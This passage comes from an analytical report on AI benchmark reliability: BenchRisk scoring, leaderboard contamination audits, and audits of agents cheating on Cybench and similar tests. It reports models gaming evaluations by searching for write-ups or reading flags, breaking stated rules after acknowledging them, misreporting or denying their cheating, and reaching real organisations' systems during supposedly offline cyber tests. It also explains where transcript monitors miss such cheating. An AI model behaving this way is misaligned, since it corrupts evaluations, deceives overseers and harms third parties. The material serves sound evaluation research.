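- *Severity* runs from 0 to 1 in four bands: marginally degraded (below 0.25), degraded (below 0.50), critical (below 0.75) and catastrophic (up to 1.00). Catastrophic means that the benchmark could immediately and irreversibly lose all its usefulness.
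- *Likelihood* is a factor based on a subjective estimate of the probability that the failure will happen and affect reliability.
- *Risk* is severity multiplied by likelihood.

McGregor and colleagues chose "failure mode" over "threat" because the term doesn't presume an attacker. Some of their entries are still threats in the previous section's sense. In one, a developer builds the benchmark's scorer into a product to filter out failing answers.

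Every failure mode starts with a likelihood of 1.0, the worst case. Each mitigation then removes a fixed fraction of whatever likelihood or severity is left. For a failure mode with initial severity *s*, and mitigations that cut likelihood by fractions *l₁, l₂, …* and severity by *s₁, s₂, …*, the calculation is:

remaining risk = *s* × (1 − *l₁*)(1 − *l₂*)… × (1 − *s₁*)(1 − *s₂*)…

points earned = *s* − remaining risk

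The paper's main example is failure mode 46, in which developers can run the benchmark an unlimited number of times. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, restricts evaluation on demand. BenchRisk estimates that this restriction lowers the failure mode's likelihood from 1.0 to 0.3 and leaves its severity at 0.8.

- Risk before: 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.80
- Risk after: 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24
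- Points earned: 0.80 − 0.24 = 0.56, which the paper rounds to 0.6

WinoGrande, a set of commonsense puzzles about pronouns, has no such restriction and earns nothing.

BenchRisk's score counts the 0.56 reduction in risk but doesn't use the 0.24 that remains. The paper's definition of mitigation includes accepting a risk, but only reductions earn points. The calculation doesn't include who decided that the remaining risk was tolerable, or for what use. A company choosing a customer-service chatbot and a regulator worried about weapons could reasonably disagree about whether to accept the same 0.24.

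The points for all the failure modes in a dimension add up to a score from 0 to 100, where 100 means the benchmark has mitigated all *known* risk. The averages below are simple means of the 26 published scores.

| Dimension | What it concerns | Average | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Random variation in the score | 54 | 86 (WinoGrande) | 0 (Wordcraft) |
| Intelligibility | Whether users understand the result | 48 | 86 (AILuminate) | 21 (Wordcraft) |
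| Correctness | Bias in the score | 46 | 77 (AILuminate) | 12 (RealToxicityPrompts) |
| Comprehensiveness | Coverage of the stated task | 40 | 59 (HellaSwag, RealToxicityPrompts) | 8 (Wordcraft) |
| Longevity | How long the result stays meaningful | 12 | 75 (AILuminate) | 0 (six benchmarks) |

Only AILuminate and the private version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, scored above 28 for longevity. The public version of ARC-AGI scored 9 and the private version 52, although the two had identical scores for comprehensiveness and consistency. BenchRisk rates the private version higher almost entirely because it is secret.

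The problems in the other dimensions are more ordinary. Sixteen of the 26 benchmarks had no mitigation for the risk that their task was defined too broadly for them to cover. Only AILuminate earned points for studying, with potential users, how to present its results.

To test how reliable the scores were, five of the authors separately scored BBQ, a test of social bias in question answering. They agreed unanimously on 117 of the 196 mitigations, one reviewer dissented on 33, and two dissented on 46. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several raters on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.53, which is usually considered moderate. The published scores should be more reliable, because a primary and a secondary reviewer discussed each benchmark until they agreed. But the test covered only one of the 26 benchmarks, and its reviewers had all helped to build the system.

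Three of the benchmarks (AILuminate, its predecessor MLC 0.5, and BBQ) share authors with BenchRisk. For three benchmarks, the benchmark's own authors entered the scores and the BenchRisk team confirmed them. AILuminate came first overall with an average of 74, which raises a concern about bias, but MLC 0.5 came twelfth with 41, so shared authorship did not guarantee a good score.

A more serious worry is that the team built its first lists from MLC 0.5 and AILuminate. The lists therefore started with the mitigations that AILuminate's developers had thought of, and a benchmark that solved the same problem in an unlisted way might get no credit. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge this bias and point out an opposite one. Reviewers who start from an early benchmark are less likely to think of failures that its design rules out, so it gets no credit for avoiding them. They also say that scores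 based on public documents are probably too low until the benchmarks' developers have had a chance to respond, and nobody has estimated the net effect of these biases.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard audit

Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, refused to produce a total at all. They audited nine configurations of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of AI agents on coding, web navigation, science and customer-service tasks. A configuration is a benchmark together with the harness or harnesses that run it. The audit deals only with ways in which a model could have obtained the answers, and divides them into three channels:

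- *Training-time exposure*: the tasks and their solutions were public, somebody could link one to the other, and they appeared early enough for the model to have trained on them.
- *Evaluation-time retrieval*: the agent had a search tool or similar, the prompt contained something to search for, and nothing technical blocked the route.
- *Pipeline leakage*: tasks, reference answers or hidden tests got into the prompts, examples, harness or scorer inputs in a documented version of the software.

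Each channel gets one of four codes. It is *open* if every precondition holds or the auditors have confirmed an incident, and *partial* if evidence supports at least one precondition but not the whole route. It is *closed* only if the negative evidence is complete within the scope of the audit. Any other channel is *unknown*.

Yang and colleagues call this coding rule fail-closed, after the engineering principle that a system should default to its safe state when something is missing. Under the rule, missing evidence never counts as evidence of safety. If nobody kept the logs that would show whether an agent found the answers online, the channel can't be marked closed, however unlikely the lookup seems. Missing evidence doesn't count as proof of an incident either. The leaderboard's repair record lists 29 visits to copies of GAIA by one harness, but the audit covered a different harness on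 the same benchmark, so Yang and colleagues marked the incident field for GAIA unknown.

Nine configurations and three channels make 27 assessments, and none came out closed.

| Channel | Open | Partial | Closed | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-time exposure | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Evaluation-time retrieval | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Pipeline leakage | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

An open channel means that a model could have obtained the answers, while a confirmed incident means that the answers actually leaked, so "none of 27 closed" doesn't show that every benchmark is contaminated. Yang and colleagues confirmed incidents in four configurations, all of them pipeline leaks. Three were current (AssistantBench, SciCode and the airline section of τ-bench) and one was historical (USACO, a set of programming-contest problems). They found no incident in ScienceAgentBench, within the limits of what they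 examined, and couldn't decide on the other four.

The rule is also part of the reason no channels are coded "closed". It requires complete negative evidence, which an outside auditor will rarely have, especially about what a company trained its models on. If no realistic benchmark can earn "closed", the code is mostly useful for showing developers what evidence to keep, and doesn't help a buyer choose between two benchmarks.

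Yang and colleagues had two authors independently code each configuration on 13 fields, and the two agreed on 90 of the 117 judgments (76.9%). Agreement varied by field. They agreed on training-time exposure in all nine configurations, but on retrieval and on leakage in only six each. On whether an incident had occurred and through which channel, they initially agreed in four of nine. The first author then proposed answers to the 27 disagreements, and the second accepted 26 of them. The most newsworthy finding, incidents in four configurations, therefore rests on the field where the coders agreed least. Yang and colleagues report this and link every final judgment to its evidence, so a sceptical reader could recheck the four cases in much less time than the whole audit took.

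### The matched-control test

An open channel raises the question of whether models benefited from it. *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, an earlier study, found that models were much better at naming the file that needed fixing on SWE-bench Verified than on tasks from outside it. One explanation is that the models remember the fixes. Yang and colleagues note that the study gave no uncertainty interval and that the outside tasks may have differed in other ways, such as bug report length. They reran the comparison with closer controls.

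The study looked for a partner for each of 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks and found 199. Each partner was a bug fix from the same project that isn't in SWE-bench, made within a year of the original, with a bug report of similar length and a similar number of changed files. The partners were chosen before any model's answers were seen. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash then read each bug report, without tools or web access, and named up to three files. An answer counted as correct if the real fix had changed at least one of those files.

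Many bug reports name the file, which gives away the answer. Reports for 63 of the benchmark tasks and 57 of the controls did this, so Yang and colleagues dropped every pair in which either report named the file. That removed 98 pairs. They dropped one more because both of its tasks concerned the same bug, which left 100.

GPT-4.1 was correct on 71% of the benchmark tasks and 61% of the controls, a gap of 10 points with a 95% confidence interval from −3 to +23. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a gap of 7 points, with an interval from −7 to +21. Both intervals include zero, so the data are consistent with either a substantial advantage on benchmark tasks or none.

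The main reason is the sample size. If all 199 pairs had remained, with the same gap and spread, the interval would have been roughly 10 ± 9 points, which barely excludes zero. But half of those pairs contained the answer in the text, so they couldn't test a model's memory. The remaining 100 also come from only ten projects, and tasks from the same project tend to resemble each other. When Yang and colleagues gave each project equal weight, GPT-4.1's gap was 10.9 points and its interval widened to between −11.6 and +33.4.

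Counting only the first file that GPT-4.1 named gave a more striking result, a gap of 16 points with an interval from 2 to 30. Yang and colleagues kept to the three-file measure they had chosen in advance. The 16-point gap was one of three secondary results for GPT-4.1 whose intervals excluded zero. Even together, these results are weak evidence, because all three are based on the same answers, Yang and colleagues didn't adjust the intervals for looking at eight combinations of model and measure, and all three intervals included zero once each project had equal weight.

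Even a clear gap wouldn't have proved memorisation, because SWE-bench Verified tasks were selected for clear descriptions, which make the right file easier to find. The control tasks were also public before GPT-4.1's training cutoff, so the model may have trained on them too, which would shrink the gap.

A second test asked the models to reproduce the fix itself. The scorer looked for exact matches to distinctive lines of the real fix and flagged only 3 of 168 outputs. Human reviewers found five outputs that reproduced part of a fix, only one of which the scorer had flagged. Both of its hits on DeepSeek-V4-Flash were false positives. Without the human check, 3 hits in 168 would have looked like good evidence that models rarely reproduce fixes. Yang and colleagues instead call the result a measurement failure and leave the question unresolved, which is the kind of information the evidence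 field in a threat table is meant to record.

### False precision

A BenchRisk score has two digits, but it is calculated from committee judgments. In the AILuminate example, suppose reasonable people could put the severity between 0.7 and 0.9 and the cut in likelihood between 0.5 and 0.9. The points earned would then range from 0.35 to 0.81. On the failure mode about developers using the benchmark's own scorer, WinoGrande earned 0.8 points and AILuminate 0.7, by different means. With uncertainty that large, nobody can tell from these scores which benchmark is better protected.

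McGregor and colleagues describe BenchRisk's likelihoods as scores that assessors assign from the available evidence, their judgment and their experience, and they plan to revise them through public discussion. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) also defines risk as severity times likelihood, but recommends calibrated probabilities, so that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Calibrating BenchRisk would require counting how often each failure occurs in benchmarks with and without each mitigation, and the 26 benchmarks are far too few for that.

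Caveats also tend to disappear when other people reuse a number. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BenchRisk* page presents the results as a "0 to 1 reliability score" with 100% of the cells observed, and describes each row as an AI model. The rows are in fact benchmarks, and people observed only which mitigations the benchmarks had adopted, not how reliable they were.

The leaderboard audit avoids this problem but has a milder one. Yang and colleagues coded all nine configurations "partial" for training-time exposure, although eight had public solutions that anyone could match to the tasks and one, Online Mind2Web, did not. They explain that their aggregation rule produced the same code for all nine because nobody knew whether the timing condition held for any of them. They print the four underlying judgments beside each code, so readers can still see the difference.

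Codes don't make reviewers agree more often. Based on the published counts, two randomly chosen BenchRisk reviewers would have agreed on about 79% of the mitigations for BBQ, close to the 77% for the leaderboard audit. The comparison is rough because some fields in the audit had more than two possible answers, but it suggests that reviewers disagree because a pipeline is hard to judge from its documents, whatever the notation. Plausible changes to the inputs wouldn't erase BenchRisk's large gaps, such as 75 against 5 for longevity, but they could erase the small ones, which I expect to be the subject of most disputes between benchmark developers.

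### Stacked mitigations

BenchRisk multiplies the effects of mitigations, so two that each halve the likelihood reduce it to 0.25, and five reduce it to about 0.03. This is right only if the mitigations fail independently. Suppose a benchmark's owner keeps the test questions and the scorer secret but stores both on the same server. A single break-in exposes both, so the true likelihood may be close to 0.5, but BenchRisk would still calculate 0.25.

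Mitigations can also depend on each other. The repair for Qwen3.6's empty answers combined three changes: letting the model write until it finished, allowing enough text for the reasoning to end, and removing the reasoning before extracting the answer. Any one of these alone might have recovered nothing, but a multiplicative rule would still have given points for it.

Singh and colleagues offer an alternative that doesn't need independence. Under their weakest-link rule, a claim about deployment can be no stronger than the weakest type of evidence it needs. BenchRisk publishes each benchmark's lowest dimension score next to its average, which shows how much the choice between them matters. WinoGrande ranks third of the 26 benchmarks by average, with 51, but its lowest score is 4. The rule has to leave out dimensions that are irrelevant to the claim, or it would reject good evidence. For example,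 longevity is irrelevant to a claim about a test that an evaluator wrote last week and ran once.

The leaderboard audit doesn't combine mitigations or channels, so it doesn't assume independence, but it also can't rank anything. A team with one engineer and 27 assessments still has to decide what to fix first, and the codes provide little guidance beyond starting with the confirmed incidents.

### Self-reports and missing rows

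BenchRisk will increasingly rely on benchmark authors to score their own benchmarks. McGregor and colleagues expect these scores to replace the ones they assign themselves, and they will not ask for evidence. They argue that benchmark authors know details outsiders can't see, and that a research paper is no stronger evidence than a direct statement, since both come from the same people. The point about research papers is fair, but it is a poor reason not to ask for logs, access records or an outside check, which are harder to get wrong by accident and harder to fake. Benchmark authors also have a reason to score generously, because a higher score makes their benchmark more attractive.

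Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) are stricter in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, which measures how well models resist prompts written to bypass their safeguards. They want verification to rest on retained evidence and independent review rather than on a developer's word alone. Under the leaderboard audit's rule, an unsupported statement would leave a channel unknown. At least four BenchRisk authors, including McGregor, also worked on the jailbreak benchmark.

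No table of threats can show that it is complete. BenchRisk's list grew quickly over the first five benchmarks and then much more slowly, which suggests that it covers most problems with benchmarks of that kind. It excludes failures specific to simulators, although many agent evaluations depend on simulated users or environments. It also omits containment. BenchRisk defines a failure mode as misleading information, so a test that damages someone else's server but returns an accurate score doesn't count as a failure. The leaderboard audit is even narrower. It omits broken tasks and examines scorers only for leaked answers.

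ARC-AGI-Private shows how a row missing from a threat table can matter. Competitors ran about 10,000 evaluations on the benchmark over four years, and its creators now suspect that this was enough for systems to overfit to the hidden tasks. BenchRisk had a row for unlimited runs but none for a limit set too high. The BenchRisk team has since proposed adding that row.

There is little outside evidence that BenchRisk's scores predict anything. McGregor and colleagues compared its longevity scores with how quickly models caught up with humans, but only seven benchmarks had suitable data, which they say is far too few to draw a conclusion. BenchRisk's correctness scores also show no relationship with the design scores from BetterBench, an earlier checklist of benchmark quality. McGregor and colleagues say the two measure different things, since BetterBench doesn't assume that developers might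 try to game the test. This could well be true, but the scores would also be unrelated if either set were mostly noise.

### Secrecy against reproducibility

The two methods conflict most over private benchmarks. BenchRisk awards points for hiding the tests and the scorer, because this keeps developers from training on them. The leaderboard audit needed public tasks, code and version histories to find leaks. Keeping these private would have made it harder for models to get the answers, but also harder for Yang and colleagues to find the leaks.

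McGregor and colleagues attribute most of the low longevity scores to academic incentives. They give the example of the NeurIPS conference's Datasets and Benchmarks Track, which strongly encourages authors to release their data. BenchRisk appeared in the same track. They want confidentiality only for benchmarks that people use to make real-world decisions, because open data helps researchers compare methods and find out where a model fails. But developers also quote research benchmarks when they sell products, whatever their creators intended.

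Maple and colleagues sort their material into levels of access. The public gets each system's overall grade, results by type of harm pooled across systems, the scoring rubric and the scorer's measured error rates. Authorised auditors and researchers can also see the prompts, the responses, the human annotations and the scorer's exact settings. Maple and colleagues won't publish individual systems' results by type of harm until the benchmark can report them with proper margins of error. They treat each release as irreversible, since nobody can recall a published prompt.

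This is probably the right approach for tests whose contents are dangerous or easy to train on, but it makes trust depend on the choice of auditors instead of on the tests. The review reported so far covers the attack implementations and was done by one of MLCommons' own member organisations.

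## How well audits detect cheating by the tested model

A threat table might list "the agent looks up the answer" as a threat, transcript review as the mitigation, and "cheating found in 0.3% of runs" as the evidence. How reliable that figure is depends on how well the review detects cheating. This can rarely be checked, but three teams audited Cybench for cheating and got very different rates. Cybench consists of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent must break into a system or analyse files to find a secret string, the flag. The challenges come from past hacking competitions, and people later posted solutions (write-ups) for many of them online.

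The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, published the first audit in November 2025. Hamin and Edelman of CAISI reported that cheating had produced a successful solution in 0.3% of its Cybench logs, and called this a lower bound. In April 2026, the Meerkat study, *Finding Widespread Cheating on Popular Agent Benchmarks* by Stein, Brown and colleagues, found cheating in 16 of 464 successful runs, or 3.4%. In July 2026, *Every Model Cheats*, by four employees of the security company Dreadnode (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues), reported cheating in 37.1% of passes. It also summarises the Meerkat study, but leaves out some of its conditions.

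| | CAISI | Meerkat | Dreadnode (no instruction against cheating) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | At least 11, including GPT-5, o3 and Opus 4 | Four models cheated; total not given | 22, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Tasks | 40 | Not given | 23 of medium difficulty |
| Denominator | All logs | 464 successful runs | 210 passes |
| What counts as cheating | Finding the flag or a write-up online, if it led to success | Solving the task by searching for write-ups or overwriting tests | Any search for a solution, or any attempt to read the answer from the test environment, in a run that passed |
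| Internet access | Yes, through general coding tools | Yes, in at least some runs | Yes, with dedicated search and page-reading tools |
| Rule against looking up answers | None | Not given | None |
| Review | Three reviewer models, then human confirmation | Not given | A reviewer model, a pattern search, a second look by the model, then a human |
| Rate | 0.3% | 3.4% | 37.1% |

### How CAISI reviews a transcript

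CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, so it used language models as reviewers. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* and its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describe the steps:

1. CAISI writes a rubric for each benchmark. It lists the known cheating risks, plus an "other" category for anything unforeseen.
2. Each category gets examples of what to count and what to leave out. On a cyber challenge, for instance, CAISI considers it legitimate to read software documentation but not a walkthrough of the challenge.
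3. The reviewer models receive the rubric, the full transcript, the original score and the intended solution. Without the score, they struggled to tell whether an attempt had succeeded. Without the solution, they often mistook a legitimate route to the flag for a shortcut.
4. Three reviewer models each name the categories that apply, with a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the relevant message numbers.
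5. CAISI averages the confidences and reports a detection if the average is at least 5.
6. A person checks every reported case of successful cheating.

CAISI refined its rubric over several rounds. It deliberately started with reviewers that were too strict and might flag every internet search. People then read the flags and tightened the rubric. Disagreements among the reviewers helped identify rules that needed rewriting.

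Through this process, CAISI confirmed four cases of cheating on Cybench, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. If those four cases account for the full 0.3% rate, CAISI reviewed between about 1,100 and 1,600 logs. The same process gave a much higher rate, 4.8%, on CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, where agents must exploit a specified software vulnerability. Several models instead crashed the target server by cruder means, and the scorer counted the crashes as successes.

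Transcript review can also find faults that lower scores. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reports that a review tool called Docent exposed benchmarks that contained several unsolvable problems.

### Why the result is a lower bound

People who read the flagged transcripts can remove false alarms, but they can't add cases that the reviewers missed. Suppose three reviewers give an attempt confidences of 7, 4 and 2. The average, 4.3, is too low for the attempt to be flagged, even if the reviewer who gave 7 was right.

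Reviewer models are more likely to miss cheating in long transcripts. Dreadnode's staff read several hundred transcripts and noticed that their reviewer model missed more cheating in those longer than 100 messages, so they added the pattern search. The average transcript in their study had about 111 messages. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared reviewer models with human annotators on 200 cases and found the models reliable on narrow checks but weak at judging whether an agent had followed its instructions throughout a long log. If the tested model remembers a write-up from training, its transcript may contain no suspicious steps.

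Some published accuracy figures look far better. The Harbor testing framework's *rewardhackbench* is a set of 1,000 labelled transcripts from Terminal-Bench 2. A reviewer based on GPT-5.4 mini caught 366 of 370 cases in which the agent had gamed the task, with two false alarms. But somebody had already found these cases, so the result doesn't measure how many unfamiliar kinds of cheating the reviewer would miss. About 85% of the transcripts also contain some form of cheating. Two false alarms among the other 158 runs is a rate of 1.3%. If only 0.3% of runs involved cheating, as in CAISI's audit, that rate would produce about four false alarms for every real case, which is why the human check is necessary.

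Reviewers' accuracy also varies with the material. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports that GPT-5 raised one false alarm and had no known misses on clear-cut programming-contest problems, but notes that others had less success with larger codebases.

Using several reviewers helps less if they make the same mistakes. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, two reviewer models agreed on 93.6% of runs. The project then collected human labels, mostly for difficult cases. The two models agreed on 23 of the labeled cases, but the human agreed with them on only 18 of those.

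An evaluator can measure misses directly by having people read a random sample of the transcripts that the reviewers passed. If 100 sampled transcripts contain no cheating, the true rate among all passed transcripts could still be as high as 3%, ten times CAISI's published figure. Lowering that limit to 0.3% takes about 1,000 transcripts with no cheating. Neither CAISI nor Dreadnode reports such a sample.

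### What could explain the gap

Kouremetis and colleagues contrast their 37.1% with earlier findings of cheating in "0.3–3.4% of traces", but these percentages have different denominators. CAISI's figure is a share of all runs, including failures. On that basis, Dreadnode's 37.1% becomes 15.4% (78 of 506), which is still about 50 times CAISI's rate. If missed cases alone explained the remaining gap, CAISI's reviewers would have had to miss 98% of the cheating, which is hard to believe.

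The definitions of cheating probably matter more. Under Dreadnode's rubric, searching for the solution is cheating even if the search finds nothing, so a pass would count as cheated even if the agent then solved the challenge by itself. CAISI counted only cheating that led directly to the solution.

Kouremetis and colleagues don't say how many of the 78 cheated passes depended on what the agent found, but their results for individual tasks give a rough minimum. On three cryptography challenges, agents with no instruction against cheating passed 20 times, and all 20 passes involved cheating. When Dreadnode forbade cheating, only 1 of 129 attempts at the same challenges was a clean pass, so nearly all of the 20 probably needed the published answer. Those 20 alone are 9.5% of passes, nearly three times the Meerkat rate, or 4% of all runs, about 13 times CAISI's rate. The definition can therefore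 explain much of the gap, but not all of it.

Three other differences could also have raised Dreadnode's rate:

- *Newer models.* The only successful cheats that CAISI found on Cybench were by o3 and GPT-5, which were among the newest it tested. One model, DeepSeek-R1-0528, appears in both audits, and neither found it solving a challenge with an answer from the web. This is weak evidence, because it also failed every task in Dreadnode's baseline.
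- *Search tools.* CAISI's agents had to reach the web through general coding tools. Dreadnode's had a search tool ready to use, and 161 of its 167 baseline runs with cheating involved the web.
- *Harder tasks.* Dreadnode left out Cybench's easiest challenges, where an agent has little reason to look for help.

Kouremetis and colleagues suggest another explanation, that instructions against cheating lowered cheating rates in other evaluations. This doesn't explain CAISI's rate, since CAISI's Cybench prompts had no rule against looking up flags or walkthroughs, but it might explain Meerkat's.

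Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so their relative effects are unknown. The easiest useful test would be to apply Dreadnode's rubric to CAISI's transcripts and CAISI's rubric to Dreadnode's, which would separate the effect of the review from the behaviour of the models. It would also account for smaller differences between the rubrics, such as how they treat guessing the flag. CAISI counts this as an unsuccessful form of cheating, which every model it lists tried at least once, while Dreadnode's rubric explicitly permits it.

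### Telling the model not to cheat

Dreadnode's main experiment tested whether instructing models not to cheat reduces cheating. Each of the 22 models attempted the 23 tasks under three conditions, giving 1,518 runs. The first condition had no instruction about cheating. The "standard" instruction told the model to solve the challenge legitimately, without searching for the solution or reading the flag from the test environment. The "severe" instruction told the model that the evaluation was monitored, listed the prohibited actions, and threatened automatic failure. Grok 4.20 stopped without doing anything on most tasks under the standard instruction, so the results exclude all 23 of its runs in that condition and cover the other 1,495. The overall pass rates for the two instructions below are calculated from the published counts.

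| | No instruction | Standard | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with any attempt to cheat | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Passes that involved cheating | 78 of 210 | 30 of 204 | 11 of 185 |
| Pass rate | 41.5% | 42.2% | 36.6% |
| Clean pass rate | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |
| Runs with cheating through the web | 161 | 76 | 25 |
| Runs with cheating through the test environment | 15 | 29 | 20 |

The overall fall in cheating is far too large to be due to chance. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) supports this finding with a different design, in which models can pass the coding tests only by cheating. According to Kouremetis and colleagues, stricter instructions in that benchmark cut cheating from over 85% to as low as 1%.

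Results for single models are much less certain, because each model attempted each task only once per condition. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that two identical runs could differ by about four tasks out of 23. Claude Opus 4.8's drop under the severe instruction, from cheating on 15 tasks (65.2%) to none, is well outside that range. Qwen3 Coder Next stayed at 17.4% throughout. In the company's shorter post about the study, Kouremetis (2026) says that the instructions increased cheating in four models, but the paper's explanation that such increases are noise is more plausible.

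The paper overstates how much cheating inflated the scores, because it attributes the whole gap between the 41.5% pass rate and the 26.1% clean pass rate to cheating. Without an instruction, Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks, only 8 of them cleanly, and the paper calls its score inflated by a factor of 2.4. With the standard instruction, it passed 20 tasks, all cleanly. It had evidently looked up answers to challenges it could have solved itself, so its raw score of 19 was a much better estimate of its ability than its clean score of 8. If the clean pass rates under the two instructions fairly measure what the models can do honestly, cheating inflated the average score by about 5 to 7 percentage points, not 15. Most of that inflation probably came from tasks such as the three cryptography challenges, which almost no model could solve without help.

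Kouremetis and colleagues also suggest that the severe instruction redirected some cheating from the web to the test environment. Seven models that hadn't probed the environment before did so under this instruction. But the total number of runs with such probing rose only from 15 to 20, which could easily be chance.

A bigger concern is that the severe instruction prohibits nearly the same actions the reviewers look for. If a model switched to a shortcut on neither list, the study would record it as honest. CAISI's "other" category is meant to catch such cases, but Dreadnode's published rubric has no equivalent.

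Dreadnode also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells the platform it used for the tests and a high cheating rate is good publicity. It didn't measure its reviewer's accuracy before the study, relying instead on a forthcoming paper partly by the same employees. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also one of the tested models and had the second-lowest cheating rate. An independent replication would therefore be valuable, although none of this shows that the findings are wrong.

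CAISI now uses both instructions and technical limits. It runs coding evaluations offline and lets agents in cyber evaluations install software and visit only approved sites. It also rewrote its rules, some of which had been too broad. On CVE-Bench, it had prohibited looking up "any additional information" about the vulnerability, although it considered downloading the affected program's source code reasonable. Such a rule puts models that obey it at a disadvantage. The clearer rules also reduced reviewers' false alarms.

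### What models admit and what their reasoning shows

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether models report their own cheating, in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. An automated monitor first read the transcripts of five models on AISI's own capture-the-flag tasks. It found that all five sometimes acted out of scope or broke the rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's charts, which range from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475). AISI regards these rates as lower bounds. It checked the monitor against cheating that people had found by hand, but its post doesn't include the resulting miss rate.

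Three of the models were also in Dreadnode's study. AISI's tasks come with rules, and for all three its rate falls between Dreadnode's rates without an instruction and with the severe one:

| | Dreadnode, no instruction | Dreadnode, severe | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56.5% | 8.7% | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | 4.3% | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.5% | 4.3% | 9.1% |

This is only a rough check because the tasks and definitions differ, but it suggests that the absence of rules explains a good deal of Dreadnode's high baseline. Neither study found a relationship between how capable a model is and how much it cheats, but CAISI's *Background* cites a study of impossible tasks in which the more capable models generally cheated more.

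When AISI asked the models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious, the models didn't consistently acknowledge the attempts, and they described them as wrong less than half the time. They often described the action but said it was allowed. AISI thinks some of these answers may reflect a genuine misunderstanding of the rules. A model's denial therefore gives an auditor very little evidence that it didn't cheat, though an admission is a useful lead.

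The models' written reasoning was also an unreliable sign of cheating. Claude Opus 4.7 adjusts how much reasoning it writes, and according to The Decoder it wrote none for the relevant action in 87% of the cases the monitor caught. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of anything unauthorised in 40% of its caught cases. The true shares could be higher, because the monitor reads the reasoning as well as the actions and is probably more likely to miss an attempt when the reasoning shows no sign of it.

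A model may recognise a rule and still break it. AISI saw models consider whether an action would be cheating and then go ahead. In Dreadnode's study, under the severe instruction, Qwen 3.6 Plus found a write-up and wrote that it should not read it. About 80 messages later, still without a solution, it read the write-up and submitted the flag. Dreadnode counted seven runs under the severe instruction, out of about 43 with any cheating, in which a model referred to the rules and then broke them.

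AISI's staff therefore also review transcripts by hand for every published capability result. AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model succeeded by cheating in those results. Like CAISI's 0.3%, that assurance is limited to cheating that a reviewer can recognise.

### When the harness supplies the answer

The Meerkat study also found a case in which the model had done nothing wrong. On USACO, a harness inserted solutions into the prompts for 107 of the 307 programming-contest problems. This is solution contamination, but the evaluator's software caused it, so it belongs in a different row of the threat table from an agent that searches for a write-up. An instruction not to cheat would have no effect, and a reviewer looking for suspicious actions would find none. A program that compares each prompt with the reference solution could catch the problem before any model runs.

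In May 2026, the *USACO* page of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard still ranked this harness first, running GPT-5, with a score of 69.71% and no note about the leak. It also marked the result as verified, which means the leaderboard's team had reproduced it, but rerunning the same harness can reproduce a leak along with the score. The score equals 214 of 307 problems. If the leak affected that run and GPT-5 passed all 107 problems with inserted solutions, it solved 107 of the other 200, or 53.5%.

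Terminal-Bench has separate penalties for models and submitters. Under its *leaderboard integrity update*, a reviewer agent checks every passing run, and a run scores zero if the model found the solution online. If the submitter altered the benchmark or gave the agent task-specific information, Terminal-Bench removes the whole submission. It removed one company's agent because the program contained encrypted solutions, and another because its setup uploaded the tests for each task, which the company called an accident. Submitters can challenge a finding of reward hacking, which is a sensible safeguard because the reviewers have raised false alarms.

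## Assumed isolation and the test-environment breaches of 2026

Transcripts can also show that a test was less isolated than its evaluator thought. In July 2026, Anthropic searched the records of its past cybersecurity tests and found that its models had broken into real organisations during tests that were supposed to be offline. The risk had been unknown, so nobody had decided to take it.

An assumption is something a threat model takes as true without anyone having checked it, whereas an accepted risk is one that somebody with authority has examined and decided to tolerate. The two can look the same in a threat table. The entry "the environment has no internet access" might come from an engineer who tried to connect from inside it that morning or from a supplier's description that nobody tested, and only the evidence field shows which. The difference matters because people rarely monitor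 for a failure they think is impossible, or make anyone responsible for it.

Writing an assumption down, as BenchShield's designers did, at least tells a user what to test.

### Irregular's offline environments

Irregular builds and runs cybersecurity tests for AI developers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes capture-the-flag challenges that Anthropic's models attempted in Irregular's environments. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access. But the internet connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company knew.

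Three models reached real systems. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the fictional target's name and gained access to several hundred rows of its production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into a third company's application and stopped when it concluded the target was real.

Either company could have found the open connection by checking every route to the internet before the first run. Anthropic says that live monitoring, or a closer reading of transcripts and network logs, would also have helped. It later admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. A company-wide security effort that spring had overlooked evaluations, especially third-party ones.

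Anthropic began its review on July 23, only because OpenAI had disclosed its own breach on July 21. It stopped all cyber evaluations the day the review began and had identified the three incidents by July 24. On July 27 it notified Irregular and the affected organisations. The two it reached had not noticed anything.

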